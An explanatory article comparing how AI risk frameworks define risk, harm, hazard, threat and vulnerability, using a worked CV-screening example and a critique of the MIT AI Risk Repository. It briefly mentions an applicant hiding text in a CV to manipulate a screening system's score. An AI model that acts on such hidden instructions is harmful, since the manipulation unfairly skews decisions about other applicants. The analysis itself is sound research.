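# Risk, harm, hazard and threat: how AI risk frameworks use the words differently

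## What do risk, harm, hazard, threat and vulnerability mean?

An AI risk framework is a published classification or structured list of the ways AI could do damage. Companies use such frameworks to decide what to test, regulators to decide what to ask about, and researchers to sort reports of things that have gone wrong. Many frameworks call their entries "risks", though one entry may name an injury, another a flaw in a data set, and another a kind of criminal. This fits ordinary English, in which "risk", "hazard" and "threat" all mean roughly "something bad that might happen". Professionals who deal with accidents, break-ins and floods use the words more narrowly, and writers on AI borrowed much of their vocabulary from those fields.

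Harm is damage or loss that people, property, society or the environment suffer. A hazard is a source or condition with the potential to cause it. A wet floor is a hazard and a broken hip is a harm, and most wet floors never break anyone's hip. A threat, in the security sense, is an actor or event that could exploit a weakness and cause harm, usually on purpose; a burglar is the standard case. A vulnerability is a property of a system or a group that leaves it open to a hazard or a threat, such as an unlocked window or brittle bones. Risk, as safety engineers use the word, is the probability of harm combined with its severity. (Some standards bodies use it more broadly, and count welcome surprises too.)

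A risk is an estimate of how hazards, threats, vulnerabilities and harms will combine, whereas the other terms refer to things one can point at, such as a wet floor or a burglar. This combination is called a risk pathway. It starts with a risk source, such as a hazard or threat, leads to an event and ends in a harm. Vulnerabilities affect how easily one step in the pathway leads to the next, without being steps themselves.

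*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a study of harms from synthetic speech, takes the idea of a pathway from environmental risk assessment. In one of its cases, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report bogus emergencies to American police, who then closed schools and forced their way into homes. A single label for this case would leave out that the callers deceived the officers, that the officers did the damage, and that the people harmed never dealt with a speech generator.

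### A CV-screening system, step by step

Suppose an employer buys a system that screens CVs and forwards the promising ones. The system learned from past hiring records that include few women, so it favours patterns that fit men's careers and gives women lower scores for departing from them. It rejects a qualified woman, who loses income because she takes lower-paid work elsewhere.

The unrepresentative records are the risk source, and they are a hazard because nobody put them there to do damage. The rejection is the event, and the lost income is the harm. The employer's vulnerability is that nobody reads the CVs the system rejects. The applicant is more vulnerable if she has no savings and lives in a town with one large employer than if she has three other offers. A threat would require somebody with a motive, such as a contractor who tampers with the hiring records so that the system will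 reject women. The event and the harm could still be exactly the same.

The numbers in this example are invented. In one year, 1,000 qualified women apply, and the skew in the records causes the system to reject 100 whom it would otherwise have passed, so the event has a probability of 0.10 per applicant. Of those 100 women, 60 soon find equally good work and 40 do not, so the probability that the event leads to harm is 0.40. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.04 chance that a qualified woman who applies will lose income along this pathway. Severity applies only to the harm, and here it is €5,000 for each of the 40 women.

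| Part of the pathway | In the CV case | What one can estimate there |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source (a hazard) | Hiring records with few women | How skewed the records are |
| Event | The system rejects a qualified woman | Probability of the event: 0.10 |
| Vulnerability | No human check; no savings or other offers | How far it raises either probability, or the loss |
| Harm | She loses income | Probability once rejected: 0.40; severity: €5,000 |
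| Risk (the whole path) | Income loss through skewed screening | 0.04 per applicant, at €5,000 each |

Two of these labels are open to argument. An engineer might call the skewed model the hazard and the records its cause, which would move each label one step along. Some researchers would also count the rejection itself as a harm. Hutiri and colleagues describe an earlier classification, by Shelby and colleagues, with a category of "allocative harms" for opportunities, resources or information withheld from marginalised groups. On that view, the woman is harmed as soon as the system turns her down, whatever the effect on her finances. Both choices are defensible, but they cause confusion when people who have chosen differently compare their lists.

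### Where the words come from

Safety engineers start from the hazard and work forward to the accident. The US Department of Defense's (1977) military standard already had entries for "mishap", "risk", "hazard", "hazard probability" and "hazard severity". A later edition, *System Safety* (2012), calls for eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risks of those that remain. A "causal factor" triggers the hazard, which may then result in a mishap, the standard's word for an accident. In an example from a US Air Force (USAF) airworthiness bulletin, an aircraft modification leaves electrical wiring too close to hydraulic lines. The hazard is the lack of separation, which is present on every flight, even when nothing goes wrong, and the mishap is an uncontrolled fire. Another USAF bulletin adds that one hazard may carry several risks. This also applies to the CV system, where the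 same skewed records could reduce women's income and lead to a lawsuit against the employer.

Information security starts instead with the possible source of an attack or failure. In the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, a threat source exploits a vulnerability, leading to a threat event that has an adverse impact. A vulnerability is a weakness in an information system or in the procedures and controls around it. Threats are often deliberate, but NIST also counts human error, failing equipment and natural disasters as threat sources. The guide gives the example of a server, which can go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. Under these definitions, the unrepresentative hiring records might count as a vulnerability,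 and the clerk who compiled them carelessly as a threat source.

Security risk assessment has to account for an adversary's intentions and reactions, which a hazard such as a wet floor doesn't have. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that somebody initiates a threat event and the chance that the event, once under way, does damage. For hostile threats, the assessor judges the first from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. Adversaries also respond to new safeguards by changing their timing, method or target, which NIST calls threat shifting. Past accident rates are therefore a much better guide to future accidents than past attack rates are to future attacks.

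The two fields also differ in what they protect. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) describes safety as aiming to stop a system from harming its surroundings, and security as aiming to stop the surroundings, often hostile ones, from harming the system. (The text is dated March 2023 but reached arXiv only in June 2026; its examples are models such as GPT-3 and Bard.) For the CV system, safety concerns what the software does to applicants, while security concerns what an applicant could do to the software, for instance by hiding text in a CV to win a higher score. Khlaaf complains that AI writers use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, and proposes that a threat can count as one type of hazard, so that a safety assessment can include a security assessment. Fitting a safety assessment into a security assessment works less well,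 because a method for protecting the system does not naturally cover people whom the system injures while working exactly as designed.

Disaster researchers add exposure, which the other two fields tend to leave implicit. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), the official definition from the UN's disaster risk office, defines disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity over a specific period. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) had used only the first three. Exposure means the people, buildings and other assets located where the hazard can reach them, and capacity means the strengths a community can draw on to cope. A flood in an empty valley is a hazard with no exposure, so it harms nobody. In the CV case, exposure is the number of qualified women who apply. With the same software and the same skew, the invented figures give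 40 women who lose income if 1,000 apply, and two if 50 apply.

Security and disaster work use "vulnerability" differently. In security, the word mostly describes the system and the organisation that runs it. The glossary that the United Nations adopted for disaster work defines it as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people, communities, assets or systems more susceptible to a hazard. The missing human check at the employer is a vulnerability in the first sense, and the applicant's lack of savings is one in the second. The heading "vulnerabilities" in an AI framework could refer to either kind, and the two need largely different remedies.

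The boundaries between these terms can also be unclear within a single field. The United Nations has a category for environmental hazards but acknowledges that many of the entries, including deforestation and sea-level rise, might be better described as drivers of hazard than as hazards.

### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

The most useful account of how the pieces fit together comes from nuclear engineering and its neighbours. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, $s_i$. It comes with a probability, $p_i$, and a measure of damage, $x_i$. The risk is the complete set of these triplets:

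$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

In a footnote they define a hazard as the same set with the probabilities taken out, $H = \{\langle s_i, x_i \rangle\}$. This clearly separates hazard from risk, but it does not quite match the body of the paper, where a hazard is simply a source of danger. Their example there is the ocean, which is the same hazard whether someone crosses it in a rowboat, at great risk, or in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, at small risk. They write this as risk equals hazard divided by safeguards. The equation is symbolic and should not be used for calculation, but it shows that more safeguards reduce the risk without ever bringing it to zero. The paper therefore uses "hazard" both for a thing that can cause harm, such as the ocean, and for a description of what that thing could do, given as a set of scenarios with their damages. Most AI frameworks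 that speak of hazards could mean either one.

Engineers often reduce the triplet to a single number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the usual formula, probability times damage, which produces units such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, and the CV example shows why. A 0.04 chance of losing €5,000 and a 0.004 chance of losing €50,000 both give an expected loss of €200 per applicant. But the first means that 40 women in 1,000 have a bad few months, while the second means that four have their careers wrecked. An employer, a court or a regulator might well treat these cases differently, but couldn't distinguish them by expected loss alone.

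Kaplan and Garrick wanted a curve in place of the single number. To draw it, the analyst puts the scenarios in order of damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of every scenario at least that bad. The curve shows the chance of losing €5,000 or more, €50,000 or more, and so on. The analyst is usually unsure of the probabilities as well. Nobody at the employer knows that the system wrongly rejects one qualified woman in ten, and the rate might be one in five or one in fifty. The full definition counts this uncertainty as part of the risk. It replaces each $p_i$ with a probability distribution over how often the scenario would occur in many repetitions, which turns the single curve into a family of curves.

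The definition depends on a list of scenarios, which is always finite and may leave out dangerous ones that nobody thought of, as a critic of an American reactor safety study had already argued. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding an "other" category and assigning it a probability as they would any scenario, using the evidence that nothing in it has happened so far. That evidence has some value for reactors that have run for many years, but little for a kind of AI system that has been in use for six months, where the "other" category may need to be assigned much of the probability.

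### Why a hazard has no probability of harm until somebody gives a context

The probability of harm from the skewed training data depends on where and how the CV system is used, even if the model stays the same. At the first employer, nobody checks the rejections, and a qualified woman has a 0.04 chance of losing income. At a second employer, a recruiter reads every rejected CV and reinstates 90 of the 100 women whom the system wrongly turned down. This lowers the chance of the event to 0.01 and the chance of harm to 0.004. At a university, students study a third copy of the system, but nobody applies for a job through it, so the chance of harm is zero.

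Hazards also have probabilities. Hydrologists state how often a river floods, and the United Nations describes each hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability. But this is the probability that a flood occurs. Whether it kills anyone also depends on who lives on the flood plain and how well they can cope. Similarly, a laboratory test of an AI model measures how often the model makes a certain error on a certain set of inputs, rather than how often the error harms someone.

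Khlaaf distinguishes a hazard from its risk, which is a pair of grades for severity and likelihood. In one example, the hazard is that a language model produces biased text that hurts or favours some groups more than others. Its severity is "critical", a grade that covers discriminatory harm that may injure several people, as well as consequential errors that affect many. Its likelihood is "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

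The example is weaker as an actual assessment. The likelihood spans a factor of a hundred and has no stated denominator. For a model that answers millions of people, one in a hundred means something very different per completion, per user and per year. NIST avoids part of this problem by tying every likelihood to a time frame, such as the next six months. The hazard description also includes the harm, so one sentence covers the source, the event and the injury. Khlaaf calls the example informal, and says elsewhere in the paper that how to determine such probabilities for AI systems is an open problem.

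A second entry in the same paper is better specified and closely parallels the CV case. The hazard is a data set that fails to represent some subpopulations, the trigger is the use of a skin-cancer classifier on non-white skin, and the potential effect is that the classifier misses a cancer. Khlaaf records the field of use (human health), the people involved and the protected characteristic at stake, and grades the risk 2B, which stands for critical severity and a "probable" frequency. The grade is still a judgement, but readers can see what it is about and dispute it because Khlaaf specifies who uses the system on whom. The code also keeps severity and frequency separate, which is consistent with Kaplan and Garrick's approach.

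Khlaaf would require assessors to write down any system's operational design domain before assessing its risk. The term comes from automated driving and means the conditions in which designers intend a system to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. For a general-purpose model, Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf criticises earlier attempts to list every possible harm from language models because they don't capture how the harms apply in specific domains or how likely those harms are.

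That standard is hard to meet for a model with thousands of uses, and a developer might prefer to average the risk over all of them. This is possible with good data on what people do with the model. But the average still describes only one context, that mix of users at that time, and it goes out of date when the mix changes. It can also hide a small group for whom the risk is high.

The same confusion affects how developers measure risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published estimates of AI risk consist largely of measurements of what models can do. A model's score on a hacking test, for example, measures a risk source. To estimate the risk, somebody has to work out who would use the skill, against which targets, by what steps and with what losses, and then assign a likelihood and a severity to the result.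 Touzet and colleagues call this work threat modelling when the path includes an adversary who intends the harm, and treat it as a special case of risk modelling.

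## What did reviewers find when they compared the frameworks?

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), a team led by Peter Slattery of the research group MIT FutureTech, set out to gather the published AI risk frameworks into one public database. In *The AI risk repository*, they extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents and sorted them under two schemes, because no single scheme fit them all. Some frameworks classify how, when or why a risk arises, while others classify hazards and harms. An entry of one kind often had no sensible place in a scheme made for the other.

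The article appeared in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. It updates a first version, also called *The AI Risk Repository*, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues released in August 2024 with 777 entries from 43 documents. An entry is any category or subcategory of risk that a document lists, so "privacy risks" can be one entry and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" another. The 2026 article at one point calls the 1,725 entries "distinct" risks, which is too strong because a category overlaps with its own subcategories and three of the 74 documents are related papers from one group at Google DeepMind.

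### One name for two risks

The reviewers use a term from psychology, the jingle-jangle fallacy, to describe the confusion that loose naming causes. People commit the jingle fallacy when they assume two different things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy when they assume one thing is two because it has two names. The reviewers' example of a jingle is "privacy", which one framework uses for a model that leaks sensitive information from its training data and another uses for freedom from government surveillance.

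A developer can reduce leaks of personal information by removing personal records from the data before training. Surveillance can involve software that works exactly as its buyer wishes, and stopping it is mostly up to legislators and courts. A company that marked "privacy" as addressed after testing its model for leaks would have done nothing about surveillance.

The reviewers' own scheme puts leaks under "compromise of privacy" and groups surveillance with disinformation under malicious use. Entries in the two groups also tend to describe different causes. In the supplement to the 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues report that 60% of the entries on compromised privacy attribute the problem to an AI system and 55% describe it as unintentional. In the group that contains surveillance, 72% attribute the problem to humans and 89% describe it as intentional.

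The privacy group still puts some different harms under one label, because it also covers the loss of confidential intellectual property. One of its examples is the Samsung employees who leaked company secrets by using ChatGPT for help with coding. That leak harmed a company by exposing its commercial secrets, which is rather different from the harm to a person whose medical records leak.

### Twelve definitions of risk, and a thirteenth

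Most of the documents never define "risk". In 2024 the reviewers found a definition in only three of 43. The 2026 supplement raises the count to twelve of 74. All nine extra definitions come from the 31 documents added to the database after the first version, so 29% of the newer documents define the term, compared with 7% of the original set. Writers may have become more careful, or the experts who recommended the newer documents may have preferred formal ones.

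The supplement quotes all twelve definitions, and they fall into four groups. Applied to the CV-screening system described earlier, they pick out different things.

| What "risk" means | Documents | The risk in the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability combined with severity | 7 | A 0.04 chance of losing €5,000, or a 0.10 chance of a wrongful rejection and its consequences |
| Effect of uncertainty on objectives | 2 | How far the unknown error rate could push the employer off its hiring goals |
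| Hazard × exposure × vulnerability | 1 | Skewed records, the women who apply, and their lack of savings or other offers |
| A harmful outcome, in one case together with the faults behind it | 2 | The lost income, with or without the skewed model |

Even the seven documents in the first row differ on what the probability refers to. In three it is the probability of a harm, in three of an event, and in one of a hazard. In the CV case, an assessor who asks about the event gets 0.10 and one who asks about the harm gets 0.04, and both could fairly say they had followed the usual definition.

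The reviewers needed a definition of risk that would fit all these documents, including the 62 without one. They used the Society for Risk Analysis's definition, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and added that the occurrence must relate to developing or deploying AI. They acknowledge that people define the term in many ways. Their definition doesn't require a probability, a severity or a victim. It was probably the practical choice, because they would have found very little to extract if they had required Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage. But it doesn't separate the parts of a risk pathway. The skewed hiring records, the rejection and the lost income all involve the possibility of something unfortunate, so all three would qualify as risks.

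### Which documents the search could find

In April 2024 the reviewers searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. They looked for documents that mentioned artificial intelligence, at least one of "framework", "review" or some form of "taxonomy", and at least one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search did not include "threat" or "vulnerability", the words security specialists would be most likely to use. So it could have missed a taxonomy of threats to machine-learning systems if the title, abstract and keywords did not contain "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

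Slattery and colleagues had reasons to leave these words out. They chose their search terms to balance finding everything relevant against retrieving too many irrelevant papers, and "threat" would have brought in many studies of single types of attack. Their rules excluded documents about only one category of risk anyway. Still, the omission makes it hard to interpret their finding that security vulnerabilities and attacks appear in 34% of the documents and make up 7% of the entries. These figures could reflect either how much framework writers care about security or which words the reviewers searched for.

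Most of the documents came from sources other than the search string, so it mattered less than one might expect. Together, the searches, reference lists, citations and expert suggestions produced 17,288 unique records. The reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learns from earlier decisions and lists the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped once relevant documents no longer turned up, leaving 9,343 records unscreened. The first model ranked one of four papers they already knew to be relevant several thousand places down the list. After they switched models, that paper appeared within the first two records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended another 122, of which 31 met the criteria.

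Of the final 74 documents, 21 came from database searches, 13 from references and citations, and 40 from expert recommendations. More than half of the sample therefore depends on whom the reviewers asked and who wrote in. The first experts they consulted included people whose documents were already on the list. These people may well know of frameworks in the security tradition that the search missed, but they are also likely to recommend work that resembles their own.

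The rules for inclusion affected the mixture of sources and harms more directly. After registering their protocol, the reviewers decided to exclude documents on a single category of risk, as well as documents that dealt with sources of risk at a high level of abstraction or with the process of assessing risk. Another rule excluded documents that discussed impacts, outcomes or consequences without specifying risks. Because the rules removed some documents about sources and some about consequences, most of those that remained call their entries risks, whatever the entries describe.

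The reviewers did not exclude everything about sources, however. The 74 include *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* and a paper on managing the root causes of AI risks. The phrase "high level of abstraction" left room for judgement, and another team could have excluded different papers. The database therefore can't show what share of all writing on AI risk concerns sources and what share concerns harms.

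### Why there are two taxonomies

In the 2024 version, Slattery and colleagues call the two kinds of framework "high-level" and "mid-level". A high-level framework lists broad factors behind a risk, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" or "Diffusion of responsibility". A mid-level framework lists specific hazards and harms, with categories such as "Misuse" or "Noisy Training Data", and mostly omits their causes.

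The narrow categories don't fit neatly inside the broad ones, although the names suggest that one kind is simply more general than the other. Noisy training data would belong under "by mistake" if an engineer caused it accidentally, but not if a saboteur did. A list of harms also has no obvious place for "by mistake", since a mistake can lead to nearly any of them. Similarly, police might file road crashes by cause, such as drink or ice, while a hospital files the same crashes by injury, and neither set of categories would fit inside the other.

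The reviewers used two taxonomies, so each entry in the database can have one label from a Causal Taxonomy and another from a Domain Taxonomy. Someone interested in discrimination can then compare entries that describe it as deliberate with those that describe it as accidental.

The reviewers built both schemes using best-fit framework synthesis. They picked an existing framework that seemed close to what they needed, tried to sort a sample of entries with it, changed whatever didn't work, and repeated this until the categories needed no more changes. For the causal scheme, they started from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies eight paths to a dangerous AI system by timing (before or after deployment) and cause (on purpose, by mistake, because of the environment, or through the system's own development).

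In the first trial, three coders found the word "cause" too broad, because the cause of a risk seemed to include intention and timing as well as whoever was responsible. They replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that this confused agents with tools, since people use guns to kill people but guns are not actors, and "actor" became "entity". The finished Causal Taxonomy records whether the entity behind each entry is a human or an AI system, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these questions has a third option, "other", for entries that are mixed or unclear.

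The Causal Taxonomy does not record the risk source itself. In the CV case, coders would classify the hiring records with few women as human, unintentional and pre-deployment, the same as a programmer's bug. So if a framework entry names a dangerous condition, its Causal Taxonomy coding omits that condition, and only the entry's place in the Domain Taxonomy can keep it.

### How an entry's wording decides its cause

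The coders took each entry as written and tried not to guess what its authors meant. This was a sensible precaution against reading their own views into 74 documents, but it means that the Causal Taxonomy classifies how risks are worded at least as much as the risks themselves.

The coders recorded AI as the cause when an entry described a model generating harmful content, and humans when it described people choosing poor training data, even though the poor data may be why the model generates that content. In the CV case, they would record "the system gives women lower scores" as caused by AI after deployment, and "the employer trains the system on unrepresentative records" as caused by humans before deployment. Both sentences describe the same pathway, and a careful author could easily choose either wording.

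The coding guide in the supplement gives similar examples for intent. An AI system deliberately designed to be biased against certain groups is an intentional risk, while one that becomes biased by accident because of incomplete training data is unintentional. The statement that AI may have an unfair bias could describe either, so the final scheme would place it under "other". Risks described in less detail are therefore more likely to end up in that category, which holds 30% of the coded entries for intent and 25% for timing.

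In 2026 the reviewers attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, with about a fifth under "other". In 2024 the figures were 51%, 34% and 15%. Between the two versions, the reviewers added 31 documents and reworded "other" to explicitly cover risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting, so the lower figure for AI systems doesn't show that they had become less to blame. Slattery and colleagues accept that assigning each risk to either humans or AI systems is a simplification, and that existing frameworks rarely discuss interactions between the two.

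Their practical advice is less cautious. They suggest that regulators could use training requirements to address risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards to address those attributed to AI. For the CV system, the remedy would then depend on how a framework's author happened to word the risk. A regulator would do better to look at the whole pathway to harm. The cheapest remedy might be to have someone read the rejected CVs.

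Some entries could not be coded by cause at all. Of the 1,725, the reviewers coded 1,480, or 86%. Another 136 lacked the necessary information, and 87 did not fit the definition of risk. These three figures add up to 1,703, which leaves 22 entries unaccounted for. (The 2024 figures of 668, 65 and 43 were one short of 777.)

The entries that reviewers discarded show how much the lists differ. One document had a category called "governance - regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a risk. The category looks like a topic heading, or perhaps a remedy. The reviewers also rejected some entries as too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". In safety engineering terms, this is a serious harm, but the entry includes nothing about who does the damage or when.

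### What the Domain Taxonomy mixes

The second scheme began as a taxonomy of risks from language models that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2022. The headings of its six areas already mixed the terms, and included "Information Hazards", "Misinformation Harms" and "Malicious Uses". When the reviewers tried to sort their entries into these areas, the entries that didn't fit were most often about failures and limitations of AI systems, security vulnerabilities and attacks, and competition between developers or failures of governance. The reviewers expanded the scheme to include all of these. This made it more complete, but it also mixed the terms further, because most of the additions are conditions that can lead to harm.

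The 2026 version has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The reviewers present it in their abstract as a classification of risks by their effects, but their note to the full table refers to "the types of hazards and harms they describe". The second description is more accurate but still too narrow, as a selection of the subdomains shows.

| Subdomain | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Damage from energy use, materials and emissions | Harm, with its sources |
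| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Lost jobs, worse jobs, wider gaps | Harm |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Skills such as deception or hacking | Hazard |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states racing each other | Hazard |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Exploitable flaws, and people exploiting them | Vulnerability and threat |
| Governance failure | Rules and oversight that lag behind AI | Vulnerability |
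| Lack of transparency or interpretability | Decisions that nobody can explain | Vulnerability |

The domain "Socioeconomic and environmental harm" includes governance failure and competitive dynamics as well as environmental harm. Weak regulation does not injure anyone by itself, but it leaves people exposed when a developer releases something unsafe, much as the missing human check does at the employer. The main table defines governance failure as the inadequate institutions themselves, but the supplement defines it as the "risks and harms" that arise when institutions fall short. Lack of transparency is similar to weak regulation. It can make a model's errors harder to find and correct, but even a completely opaque model may do little damage if it makes no errors.

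A single pathway can therefore fall under several subdomains. The CV system fits best under unfair discrimination, for which the supplement gives discriminatory hiring as an example. If nobody can tell why the system rejects women, it also involves a lack of transparency. If no regulator checks hiring software, it involves governance failure, and if enough employers buy the system, it increases inequality. The reviewers accept that the domains overlap, but their coders put each entry in the single most relevant subdomain. They would put an entry that stressed the system's opacity in a different subdomain from one that stressed its discrimination.

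None of this matters much for a checklist, which is how Slattery and colleagues suggest companies use the 24 subdomains when they review a product. A checklist can include both "is it opaque?" and "does it harm the environment?", since each is worth asking. The mixture becomes a problem when someone tries to rank the items. The reviewers call for research on the severity and likelihood of the risks in the database. That is feasible for environmental damage, but the severity of opacity depends entirely on what the opaque system does and to whom.

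The 2024 version described a closely related limit of the database, which did not separate instrumental risks from terminal ones. A terminal risk is bad in itself, like the loss of income in the CV case, while an instrumental risk matters because of what it may lead to, like a model that nobody can inspect. The 2026 text no longer contains this statement, though it still says that the database does not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. The limit remains because neither taxonomy has a field for marking an entry as instrumental or terminal.

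MIT now uses the same risk domains to sort real-world AI incidents and AI laws on the repository's website. Visitors can also filter the incidents by type and severity of harm. The separate harm filter is a good idea because an incident's domain may describe its source rather than the harm it caused.

The mixture also affects the gaps the reviewers report. They found that the frameworks cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains (range one to 20), and they warn that partial coverage could make risk assessments incomplete. But a framework organised by cause will tend to score low on a list made up largely of hazards and harms, so a low score doesn't by itself show that it has overlooked anything. The two documents that the 2024 version cites as examples of high-level frameworks cover four and two subdomains. Yampolskiy's, the starting point for the Causal Taxonomy, covers four. The mid-level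 examples, by Weidinger and colleagues and by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, cover 13 and nine. Some of the difference probably comes from subject matter, since the high-level examples concentrate on very large dangers.

### What the review did not count

Neither version of the review measures how each framework uses the words risk, harm, hazard, threat and vulnerability. The supplement notes that the documents variously describe their subject as risks, harms, ethical issues, concerns, challenges and social impacts, but it gives no figures. The reviewers also did not count how many of the 1,725 entries name a source, an event, a weakness or an injury. Their evidence that frameworks differ in kind comes from trying to fit them together and from the examples they chose to report. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it gives little indication of how common it is.

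The reviewers know of only a few earlier systematic reviews. They cite two, one by Thilo Hagendorff on generative AI and one by Scott McLean and colleagues on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Both cover a narrower range of systems and are among the 74 documents.

The database is public, so another team could sort the entries again by their place on the risk pathway. At least two people would need to code each entry independently, which the original team mostly didn't do. When Slattery and colleagues began screening documents, two of them compared their decisions on 23 records and agreed on 21. But a single reviewer then assigned each entry to its categories, consulting the others where necessary. The 2026 article acknowledges that duplicate coding would have reduced the risk of error, and that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort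 new risks in the same way. Agreement might be high for an entry such as "greenhouse gas emissions from training" and much lower for "bias", which can mean a flaw in the data, a pattern in the decisions or a harm to the people they affect.

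## What do the frameworks list under these names?

The title of an AI risk framework does not reliably describe its entries. Lists of harms also include things that only lead to harm, and lists of risk sources include some of the results. The categories were usually chosen for a practical task, such as testing a chatbot or labelling news reports, and they often work well enough for it. But someone who uses the entries elsewhere and relies on the word in the title to interpret them can misread them.

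### Lists of harms

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from the use of a system in the world, so someone must experience a harm for it to count. The researchers, most of them at Google, drew their list from 172 papers and frameworks. They finished reading in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, so their examples come mainly from image tagging, search engines and voice assistants.

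Many of the entries fit the definition. "Increased labor", for instance, is the extra effort people make when a product works badly for them. One study that Shelby and colleagues cite found that speech recognition had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and people in another study described changing the way they talked so that the software would understand them. The CV case would count as two harms. Shelby and colleagues give software that favours men's CVs as an example of "opportunity loss", so the rejection would fall under that entry and the lost income under "economic loss".

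Entries such as "demeaning social groups" fit less well. The example there is a finding that an online advertising system displayed adverts containing the word "arrest" more often in searches for first names associated with Black people. A woman who searches for her own name and sees such an advert has an adverse experience, and she may lose a job if an employer sees it. Until somebody sees the advert, though, it is only a hazard. Shelby and colleagues could reply that being demeaned is bad even if nobody loses a job, and many people would agree, but the advert demeans people only if somebody sees it.

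They found that researchers also defined the same harms inconsistently. They kept the dominant term where there was one, and in this way reduced 169 initial codes to 20 entries. Even authors who all say "harm" use the word for things of quite different sizes, from one person's annoyance with a voice assistant to damage to a country's elections.

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) based *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* on incidents instead of papers. They belong to a volunteer group organised by AIAAIC, which runs a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and related technology. They focus on harms "as distinguished from causes or risks", partly so that the list will not depend on any particular technology. This is a good reason, because a broken leg is the same injury whether a robot or a delivery van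 causes it, so the list won't go out of date when someone invents a new kind of robot.

The taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. "Loss of life", "property damage" and "livelihood loss" are harms on anyone's definition. "Impersonation/identity theft" is harder to place, because the volunteers define it as stealing an identity "in order to defraud, mock or otherwise harm" its owner, so the harm comes after the theft. They define "over-reliance" as an obsessive belief in the accuracy of a technology, which leads to addiction, anxiety and a lack of critical thinking. Such a belief is a hazard, meaning a condition that could cause harm. They define "increased competition" as the unethical use of technology to gain market share, which is a kind of conduct.

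Abercrombie and colleagues tested their labels between February and April 2024 by making over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, and reworded definitions where annotators disagreed. They acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tried the taxonomy by then. Outside annotators might have found some definitions unclear, but they would not necessarily have noticed the mixture of causes and harms, because two people can agree that an incident involved impersonation without asking whether impersonation is a harm.

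### Lists of causes

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), one of the older lists of causes, treats the AI system itself as the hazard and classifies the ways it might become one. Its eight entries have names such as "On Purpose – Pre-Deployment" and "By Mistake – Post-Deployment". A janitor who sabotages software during development falls under the first. Under "Environment – Post-Deployment", Yampolskiy imagines a cosmic ray that flips the one bit responsible for a system's friendliness.

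Much of the paper concerns machines far more intelligent than people, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Its successor, the Causal Taxonomy in the AI Risk Repository, started from Yampolskiy's scheme because the scheme was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. The original is fairly consistent in listing causes, with an occasional lapse. In the conclusion, Yampolskiy describes technological unemployment as "a mild type of danger in our taxonomy", although unemployment is a possible effect of AI, not a way for AI to become dangerous.

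Yampolskiy takes the phrase "artificial intelligence hazard" from a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as a class of computer-related risks in which "the threat" comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication. This definition already used hazard, risk and threat to mean more or less the same thing. Bostrom's paper also has "information hazards" in its title and "potential harms" in its subtitle.

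*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) later gave Yampolskiy's scheme another label, a taxonomy of risks, and observed that it covers every pathway regardless of likelihood or severity. In safety engineering, those two quantities make up a risk. Without them, a list of pathways can help an engineer think of things that might go wrong, but not decide which to worry about first.

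Steimers and Schneider, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, ask in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022) what an inspector should examine before a factory relies on AI to keep workers away from machinery. They use the safety engineer's definition of risk and describe a full procedure for assessing it. The sources of risk are an input to that procedure, to be weighed later for a particular system and workplace.

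Steimers and Schneider's sources of risk include system hardware, the security of the system against attack, and its degree of automation. They also include "fairness" and "privacy", which are odd names for sources of risk because people want a system to have both. Presumably they mean the lack of them. But an unfair decision is itself a result, which Steimers and Schneider trace to imbalanced data sets, human prejudice in the training data and badly chosen objectives. In the CV case, the hiring records would be the source, and the system's unfair decisions would be the result.

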